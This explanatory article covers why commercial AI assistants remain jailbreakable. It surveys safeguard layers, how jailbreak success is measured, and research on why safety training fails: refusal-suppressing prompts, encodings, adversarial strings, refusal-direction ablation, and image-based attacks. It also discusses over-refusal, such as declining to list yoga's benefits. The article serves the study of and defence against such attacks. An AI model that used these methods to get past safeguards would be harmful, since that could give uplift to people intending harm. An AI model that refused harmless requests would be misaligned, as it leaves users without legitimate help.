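# Why commercial AI assistants can still be jailbroken, and what this does to users' trust

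## Jailbreaks and the safeguards of commercial assistants

A commercial AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a product built around a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. These models learn a great deal about chemistry, biology and computer security from their training data, and some of that knowledge could help someone do serious harm. The companies therefore add safeguards. They train the models to decline harmful requests, and they filter prompts and responses, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an assistant that gets past these safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October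 2025.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a virus culture keeps dying and asks why. Specialists call the knowledge needed to answer "dual use" because it can help people with good or bad aims. The user could be a student working on vaccines or someone who intends harm, and the assistant can't tell which from the question alone.

The company's software first puts a block of standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the question. Users normally never see it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the Claude website's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. But the company wrote those instructions before the virus question arrived, and the model receives them as text alongside the user's message, so they can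 influence the model but cannot stop it from answering.

The model then processes the system prompt and the whole conversation so far, and produces an answer or a refusal. It can therefore respond differently when the question about cultures follows several others about avoiding detection. Safety training shapes the model's choice, but generalises imperfectly to requests unlike the ones it covered. The model cannot check whether the user really is a student. It also has little or no access to what the same person asked last week, although OpenAI now passes some safety signals from one conversation to the next.

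Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the assistant's main model, that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model released that September, describes two tiers of checks. A fast classifier scans every conversation and checks only whether the subject is cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. If it is, a slower model, trained to reason about the company's rules, examines the reply and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes, instead of reading text. These can pause the answer on the user's screen until another check clears it. In ChatGPT's image generator, OpenAI checks incoming text and images, and then the finished picture.

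The virus question would probably set off the subject classifier, since OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help it restricts. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, detected a biology question like this one, Anthropic had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead and told the user about the switch.

A classifier covers only the subjects its makers chose. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, the area that companies defend most heavily. It also warned that a monitoring model weaker than the assistant may fail to understand text that the assistant understands easily.

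Some harm is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for accounts whose use looks harmful in aggregate, such as those running automated influence campaigns. This requires records, and with Fable 5 Anthropic began keeping all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days. Such monitoring usually takes effect after the assistant has already given some answers. It is weakest against people who split their work across several accounts or products, a tactic on OpenAI's list of threats.

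The last safeguard acts on the user's account. OpenAI can monitor a suspicious account more closely, apply stricter blocking to it, invite its owner to apply for vetted access, or ban it. Trying to get round the safeguards can itself be grounds for action, since the usage policies described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* forbid it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this covers breaches of any of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it doesn't show how many accounts were banned for jailbreaking. A banned user may also open another account or try a competitor's assistant. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool.

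### Terms, with a bookshop for illustration

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI assistant to do something it is supposed to refuse. For example, a bookshop's assistant instructed never to give away the end of a detective novel might name the murderer to a customer who claims to be the book's proofreader. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works for most forbidden requests in a domain, as the proofreader claim would be if it worked for nearly every novel in the shop. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

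In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a customer asks an assistant to summarize some online reviews, and one reviewer has planted a line telling it to recommend the reviewer's own books. OpenAI also applies the term to users who try to override a developer's instructions, but those cases are closer to jailbreaks. A customer who photographs a book cover and asks for the title is using multimodal input, meaning images, sound or video as well as text. Users can make harmful requests through any of these kinds of input, and OpenAI separately tests forbidden requests that combine words and pictures.

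Safeguards can also block harmless requests. If an assistant declines to say which poison Agatha Christie used in a certain plot, that refusal is a false positive. If it habitually refuses such questions, it is over-refusing. Stricter safeguards tend to increase both. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Anthropic reports a similar tradeoff in coding, where its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

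### An embarrassing answer and a dangerous one

A screenshot of an assistant breaking its rules shows that the rules can be broken, but whether anyone is in more danger depends on uplift, which is how much the answer adds to what a person could already do with a search engine or a textbook. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained general information already in public sources. Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, but it was right to consider whether the outputs added anything to what was already public.

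OpenAI builds its biological safeguards on the same distinction. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer because it hypothesizes that an attacker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, and that each refusal, block or ban makes this help harder to get. When outside testers report a jailbreak, OpenAI assesses how wide a range of prohibited requests it works on, and then how much of the model's ability remains, since an attack can make a model compliant but less competent.

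The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance is a poor guide to risk, because an answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to understand. But the universal jailbreaks its testers built drew out forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute also found in one study that people without scientific training who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

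### How testers measure success

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that it gets an assistant to answer. This rate depends heavily on who judges the answers and how many tries the attacker gets.

Testers have too many answers to read themselves, so they use software called a judge to mark them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small, freely downloadable models, with 50 harmful requests for each model, and had three judges mark the results. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted one attack, which relied on translation, as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that scored whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read the final answers of one of the three models,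 they found that 31 of 50 were just the request translated back into English, with neither a refusal nor any help.

Better judges exist, but they also make mistakes, which affect published success rates. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human markers. On a hard set of 330 answers with no outright refusals, the best judge agreed with the humans 95.2% of the time and counted 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. The weakest agreed 85.5% of the time, but the humans had marked more than a third of its reported successes as failures.

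The number of tries matters as much. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is then 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts (1 − 0.98⁵), just over 50% in 35, and 98% in 200. The safeguard is the same throughout. When the security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models against prompt injections, attackers got through to GPT-5.6 Sol an estimated 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts per scenario, and to GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time. If the attempts were independent, those rates would correspond to roughly 2% and 0.6% for a single attempt.

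Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get an answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, a small model from 2023, the same 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. In the main test, none drew an answer that the stricter judge counted as harmful. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, half drew at least one such answer. The model had no classifiers around it and there was no user account to suspend, so the result is weak evidence of the rate for a commercial assistant. But it shows that a model can refuse a request once and still answer it on another try.

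Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. That chance rises when a person reads each refusal and adjusts the next message, and falls when an account moves to stricter blocking after the tenth try. Requests also differ in difficulty. If one request in fifty always gets an answer and the other forty-nine never do, the average success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 200, while the formula gives 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance separately for each of 100 harmful prompts. Raising the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary left the average mostly flat but spread the chances for individual prompts much further apart.

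For these reasons, success rates from different studies can seldom be compared directly. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A success rate for a model alone also can't be used as the rate for the full system, or vice versa. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak evaluations of GPT-6 Astra on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in ChatGPT. The industry distinguishes these model-level measures from system-level ones, as in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025).

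### Who is attacking

An ordinary user can sometimes jailbreak an assistant with only the public product and tricks that circulate online. The UK AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards of two systems released six months apart. For the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours of expert work and a new universal jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

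A skilled outsider also sees only the replies and has to infer which safeguard blocked a request and why. Experience helps a good deal with this. FAR.AI, which measures the effort of breaking a model in dollars, found that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Testers with inside access have to guess much less about how the safeguards work. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private firms a special connection that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. Its own testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules, and they had automated attackers and a very large computing budget. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In-house testing found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against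 them. A jailbreak found with inside access proves that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider would find it. If testers with this access find nothing, that is better evidence of strength than a failed search by outsiders, though only for the attacks tried and the hours spent.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a complete defence against jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type. Both companies also admit that their safeguards affect legitimate users. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In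 *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Why do safeguards still fail after years of effort and several layers of defence? And how do both the failures and the safeguards harm people who use these assistants for ordinary things?

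## Why safety training failed on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, users were already sharing jailbreaks on social media. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) investigated why these jailbreaks worked. They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced that March, and Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had introduced in April as safer and harder to attack. They compared both with a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

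### The 2023 test

The researchers began with 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's test data. These were hard targets because the companies had used such examples to guide their safety training. The researchers put each request to the models in 30 ways, including the plain request, and marked the answers by hand. They counted an attempt as successful if the model gave a harmful answer to the question, and did not check whether the answer was correct.

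GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests when asked plainly, and Claude answered none. The best single method got answers from GPT-4 94% of the time, and a different one got answers from Claude 84% of the time. At least one method worked on each model for every request, though this assumes the attacker can make more than two dozen tries.

A method can do well on 32 requests because its inventors tuned it to them. To guard against this, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 generate more harmful requests, kept the 317 that both models refused, and did not look at them until they had collected the results. The best method for each model succeeded on 93% of these requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. Trying the top three methods in turn raised the rates to 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces, so these results are for the models themselves rather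 than the consumer assistants built on them.

Claude resisted every attack that relied on role play, including one that worked on GPT-4 75% of the time, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. But under the same role-play prompts, Claude also refused to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature, and it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

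### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process, which they named competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives are training goals that conflict. Suppose the bookshop's assistant has learned to write in whatever style customers like and never to reveal an ending. A customer asks who the murderer is and adds harmless-looking style rules that exclude the phrases the assistant would normally use to decline. The assistant has to break these rules to refuse. If it follows them and starts agreeably, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue and answer, because a cheerful opening seldom leads to a refusal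 in ordinary writing.

The researchers checked this by changing the wording of their attacks. When the prompt's rules excluded typical refusals, GPT-4 answered 25% of the 32 requests and Claude answered 16%. When the rules instead encouraged apologies, neither model answered any. In another test, GPT-4 answered 22% of requests when the prompt called for an agreeable opening, but 6% when it called for a plain greeting. Claude answered none in either case, so this test supports the explanation only for GPT-4.

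Mismatched generalization means that a model has abilities its safety training doesn't cover. If the bookshop trained its assistant to keep endings secret with only modern English questions, a customer who asks in Latin may well learn the murderer's name, because the assistant can read Latin but was never trained to refuse in it. The same gap can exist between text and images.

Wei and colleagues demonstrated the effect by writing requests in a standard computer encoding that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of these requests and Claude 38%. GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to attack in this way than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only 3%. In 91% of cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo neither refused nor answered, apparently because it could not read the encoding.

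For this reason the researchers doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Safety training has to cover every new ability a model gains. The most successful attacks combined several simple ones, and there are far more possible combinations than a company could train against. Making models larger would also leave the conflict between goals in place. OpenAI's training method for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, penalised the model for drifting too far from its pretrained behaviour while also teaching it to behave safely.

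Both explanations were hypotheses, because Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models and had to infer causes from the models' replies. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated them as hypotheses and described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

### Attacks that carried over from open models

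Wei and colleagues wrote most of their attacks by hand. The same month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that software could find attacks automatically, without access to a commercial model's inner workings. Their program searched for strings of text that made small open models, which anyone can download and inspect, likely to go along with a harmful request. The researchers then added these strings to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial models.

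| Model | Plain request | Best single attack | At least one attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant version) | 0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The differences between models are hard to interpret. One of the open models, Vicuna, had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it was more like GPT-3.5 than like the others. Zou and colleagues thought this might explain why GPT-3.5 did worst. PaLM 2's rate is somewhat inflated because its answers varied and the researchers counted a success if any of eight answers contained harmful help.

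Claude 2 resisted almost all of the attacks, but perhaps not through safety training alone. Zou and colleagues noticed what looked like a separate content filter on Claude's website, and they got a harmful answer from Claude 2 after someone prepared the conversation by hand. The attacks still carried over to models that other companies had built separately. The researchers suggested that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

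A company can defend its commercial assistant by hiding the model's internals and limiting how often each user tries, but an attacker can do the slow part of the work on a different model, where the company can't see it.

### The first words of an answer

The program that Zou and colleagues wrote only tried to make the model begin by agreeing, and the rest of the harmful answer usually followed. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of an answer.

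The chance that a model writes a particular harmful answer is the chance that it writes the opening, multiplied by the chance that it continues from there:

P(whole answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, which makes the model look safe in ordinary tests. But if something gets the model past the opening, the second factor is as high as before.

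Qi and colleagues compared two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, before and after safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained versions began with one of a couple of stock refusals more than 96% of the time. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with a short apology and refusal. The same opening reduced Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The researchers also compared the probabilities that versions with and without safety training gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed most at the start and much less later on.

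They blame the examples used in training. People who write example answers do not write one that starts to explain a crime and then stops to refuse. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so training has little chance to correct what follows one.

If this is right, training on such broken-off answers should help. The researchers made 256 of them and used them to train Llama 2 further. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% afterwards. With 40 tokens supplied, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's general quality barely changed.

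The extra training helped less against the automated attack from Zou and colleagues. The attack's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. So shallow training explains much, but not all, of this model's weakness.

Later work suggests that the first-words problem results from particular training methods and that companies could avoid it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal activity grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even if the model keeps writing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of three models' training examples. This roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe text compared with a standard method, and the effect lasted well beyond the opening words.

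### One direction inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal inside the model in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list can be pictured as a point in space, and a change that affects many of the numbers together as a direction. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result was a direction that seemed to control refusal.

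"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a pattern of internal activity, called a direction, that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability. The largest Llama 3 model tested scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before.

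This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT or Claude do not have, but it may show what a jailbreak does. Arditi and colleagues found that adding one successful attack string to harmful requests kept a small model's activity along the refusal direction about as low as it was for harmless requests. Parts of the model that normally attended to the harmful request attended to the added string instead. A random string of the same length had no such effect. The result is suggestive, but the researchers examined only one string on one model and warned that their findings might not hold for commercial models.

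The single-direction explanation of refusal has also turned out to be too simple. Even in the original study, the smallest Llama 2 model answered 79.9% of harmful test requests after the researchers removed the direction, but only 22.6% when it also had its standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including some made for safety and others made because the model lacked an ability or enough information. Each set had its own direction, and removing one left other parts of the refusal mechanism in place. The single direction is still a useful tool, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used it to study two newer open models.

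*Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes inside a model. A jailbroken model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. That looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization, because the model understood the request but other objectives outweighed refusal. When an unfamiliar format keeps the model from recognising the harm, the failure presumably happens earlier. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the "refusal direction" they identified might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

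### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

Perhaps no amount of ordinary safety training could prevent jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will make it do so.

They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved. Let *α* be the weight of the bad writer before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes *α* small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever writer seems likelier to have produced it. If each sentence of the prompt is typical of the bad writer, each one shifts the odds in that writer's favour. The size of the shift depends on *β*, which measures how easily the two writers can be told apart. A prompt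 of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

Here *ε* is how far the model's behaviour may still fall short of the bad writer's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Because of the logarithm, making *α* much smaller lengthens the prompt an attacker needs only slightly. If *α* is one in a billion, *β* is 10 and *ε* is 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences. Training the model until *α* is a thousand times smaller adds only about 0.7 of a sentence. Generating several answers and picking the best-behaved one also adds only logarithmically to the length. Standing safety instructions help more, since the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to them. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also make the attack harder.

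The proof assumes that the model's behaviour divides into a good part and a bad part, and that the bad part has a weight above zero. The two parts must remain distinguishable however long the text gets, and the bad part must stay bad whatever the prompt. The proof also assumes that the model does not change while in use and that there is room for a prompt of the required length. It does not cover classifiers that block the answer or companies that close the user's account.

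Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not determine how difficult an attack is. Nobody knows *α* or *β* for a commercial assistant, and the result is very sensitive to *β*. If *β* were 0.1 instead of 10, the formula in the example would give 244 sentences rather than 2.4. A short prompt can also be extremely hard to find. Wolf and colleagues built their prompts by sampling text from the bad writer, which an outsider cannot do with Claude or ChatGPT.

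They could not do it with a real model either, since there is no known way to separate out its bad part. For their experiments on Llama 2, they used a stand-in trained to behave badly. Text from the stand-in made the original model behave badly after about as many sentences as the theory predicted, but they tested traits such as disagreeableness, not detailed help with weapons. The theorem is a good reason not to promise that training alone will stop every jailbreak, but it gives no reason to think that every jailbreak takes little effort.

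### Training models to reason about the rules

The biggest change in safety training since 2023 has been to teach models the rules themselves. In older methods, a company used its written rules to judge answers, and the model learned the pattern from many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the rules directly to its o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

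OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, then gave it various requests with the relevant safety rules and had it reason before answering. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that the model learned to recall and apply the rules without being given them. In a further round of training, a second model, which was given the rules, scored the answers.

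This approach addresses mismatched generalization. In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded question about avoiding the police and adds instructions meant to make the model answer. The model decodes the question, identifies the trick, checks the request against the rules and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless questions.

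Giving a model more time to reason can also help. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early o1 models reasoned while under attack. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring planted instructions, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer, even though the models had no special training against these attacks.

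For harmful requests, however, attackers often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not remove these loopholes. Even human markers struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. Neither of the 2023 explanations quite covers this problem. If the rules do not settle whether to answer a dual-use question, a model can follow them perfectly and still help someone who intends harm.

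Studies of smaller open models give further reasons for caution. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning improved resistance to prompt injection but made models easier to attack if the attacker could see the reasoning. The reasoning may also have little influence on whether a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that, in four open reasoning models, a simple statistical test could predict eventual refusal from the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The test's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%.

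Ri and colleagues then compared the models' decisions with reasoning switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome either way. Where reasoning did change the outcome, it mostly made a model more or less willing to answer in general, and did not make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Reasoning models may therefore have their own version of the first-words problem, in which the decision is largely made before the reasoning begins. However, the study did not test jailbreaks directly, and its largest model had only about 20 billion parameters, so large commercial models may behave differently.

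Of the explanations from 2023 and 2024, mismatched generalization has held up best. It predicts that an attack will stop working once a model can apply its rules to an unfamiliar kind of request, as o1 did with the coded question, and that attackers will then look for something else the training missed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) gives a small example from attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI had trained to reason about safety. One familiar technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and combinations of familiar techniques succeeded in up to five.

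Competing objectives also still apply, because companies want their assistants both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and these goals conflict when a request is unclear. Training a model to give partial, safe answers reduces this conflict but does not end it. Researchers still use both ideas. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them, and *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in commercial AI services, repeats them. This continued use suggests that the categories are useful, but it does not show how much each contributes to failures in today's assistants.

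According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), separate classifiers have since become the main safeguard in commercial use, after doing best in extensive testing. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a filter has to be about as capable as the model it protects, anticipating the UK AI Security Institute's warning about weak monitoring models.

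## Harmful requests conveyed through images

Most of the training described so far teaches a model to refuse harmful text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also accept pictures, so a user can put the harmful part of a request into a drawing or photograph and keep the typed message innocent-looking. The user is the attacker here, unlike in prompt injection. Researchers have tested since 2023 whether refusals learned from text also work on such pictures, and the results vary a good deal by model and kind of picture.

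### How a picture reaches the language model

To make a language model accept pictures, developers usually attach a vision encoder, a separate network already trained to recognise what pictures show. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of small patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A connector, often a small network itself, converts these lists into the form the language model expects, and the language model processes them together with the user's words. The combined system is called a vision-language model.

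Words come from a fixed vocabulary, so the same tokens recur throughout training. The numbers that represent a picture can take almost any value and need not match those of any word. If the bookshop's assistant learned from typed questions never to name the murderer, it may still do so when a customer sends a drawing of the novel's last scene and asks who the culprit is. This is another example of mismatched generalization, like the question in Latin.

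Adding a new kind of input may also damage what a model has already learned. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary text jailbreaks succeeded more often on Qwen2 Audio, an open model, than on the language model it was built on. The researchers attributed this to the audio training.

### Patterns of pixels

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Luke Bailey and their respective colleagues showed that someone with access to a model's internals could use software to adjust the pixels of a picture until the model misbehaved. Qi's team found that one such picture could make a model answer many different harmful requests. The picture does not have to show anything harmful, because its effect comes from the pattern of pixels.

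To attack ChatGPT or Claude this way, an outsider would have to make the picture on an open model and hope that it also worked on them, as the strings of text found by Zou and colleagues had. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open models. A picture made for one model always jailbroke that model in fewer than 500 rounds of adjustment, whether or not the model had safety training. But it failed on the other models, including those that shared its vision encoder or its language model. The researchers then made pictures that worked on eight models at once. This took about as many rounds as attacking one model, but the pictures still failed on every model outside the group.

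An image made to jailbreak one model carried over to another only when the two were nearly identical. In one experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues attacked a model, then tried the image on three others built from the same initial components but trained on some additional data. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The image raised the score on these three models from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model attacked. The effect faded with further training. The researchers did get strong results against some targets by attacking eight nearly identical models together, but nobody outside the AI companies has eight models that similar to ChatGPT. They tried hard to make images transfer and mostly failed, though they did not claim that transfer was impossible.

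*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that text jailbreaks transfer more readily than image jailbreaks because separately trained models still process the same words, so text that works on one may work on another. A picture acts more like a direct disturbance of a model's internal activity, which differs from model to model. This explanation fits the paper's own experiment, in which text jailbreaks carried over within the family of open models where Schaeffer's pictures had failed to.

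Better methods have since produced pictures that work more often on models other than the one they were made on. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, made a single picture using one small open model and tried it on five others. On one set of harmful requests, the average success rate rose from 40.6% without an attack to 71.1% with the picture. The gain was much smaller on three small commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, where the average rose from 20.0% to 32.3% on requests that excluded the most harmful ones. Two older pixel methods averaged 11.5% and 14.6% on these models, lower than with no attack.

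The newest success rates are higher. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, tested two leading commercial models in September and October 2026, with GPT-6 as the judge. Their pictures succeeded on 41.9% of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages cover 13 subjects, some of them mild. On GPT-5.6, the rate was 59.8% for financial advice but 20.6% for illegal activity. Cui and colleagues had dropped financial, legal and health advice from one of their test sets because models may differ on whether such answers are harmful, which can inflate success rates. On the commercial models, Zhang's team compared its pictures with an older image attack but not with plain requests, so it is hard to tell how much the pictures raised the success rate.

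Zhang and colleagues also relied on small classifiers that predict how the target model will respond to a picture. Training these classifiers requires the target's own responses to jailbreak pictures, so an attacker could not do all of the slow work on an open model. They would have to get those responses from the commercial model, where the company might notice. More is now possible than when Schaeffer's attempts failed, but a picture made on another model still fails against leading models more often than it works.

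### Pictures that imply the harmful part

A much simpler attack writes the request as text in the image. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, but the model must be able to read the text. Companies can defend against this attack by using software to extract the text and check it like a typed message. The attack now works poorly on several leading models. On a common set of harmful requests, FigStep, a well-known attack of this type, succeeded 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 10.1% on both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, it succeeded 45.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model.

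Those figures come from Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its main subject is pictures with no harmful writing to extract. The researchers devised four tests:

- The visual cipher measures whether a model will carry out a request that it first has to decode from symbols.
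- Object replacement measures whether a model will infer from the rest of a scene that a harmless object stands for a harmful one, and then act on that.
- Text replacement measures the same thing with a word missing from, say, a book cover or a sign.
- The visual riddle measures whether a model will act on a forbidden idea that it has to work out by analogy.

A high success rate on any of these tests could simply mean that puzzles fool the model. To find out what the pictures contributed, Azulay and colleagues wrote a text-only version of each test. They replaced the symbols with made-up words and the scenes with sentences, and put the riddles in writing. The two replacement tests shared one text version.

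The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a public test set, and covered six kinds of harm. The researchers tried each request five times on each model and counted a success if any attempt worked. For the riddles, they instead tried combinations of alternative riddles and counted a success if any combination worked. On Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded 15.1% of the time on one attempt and 40.9% within five.

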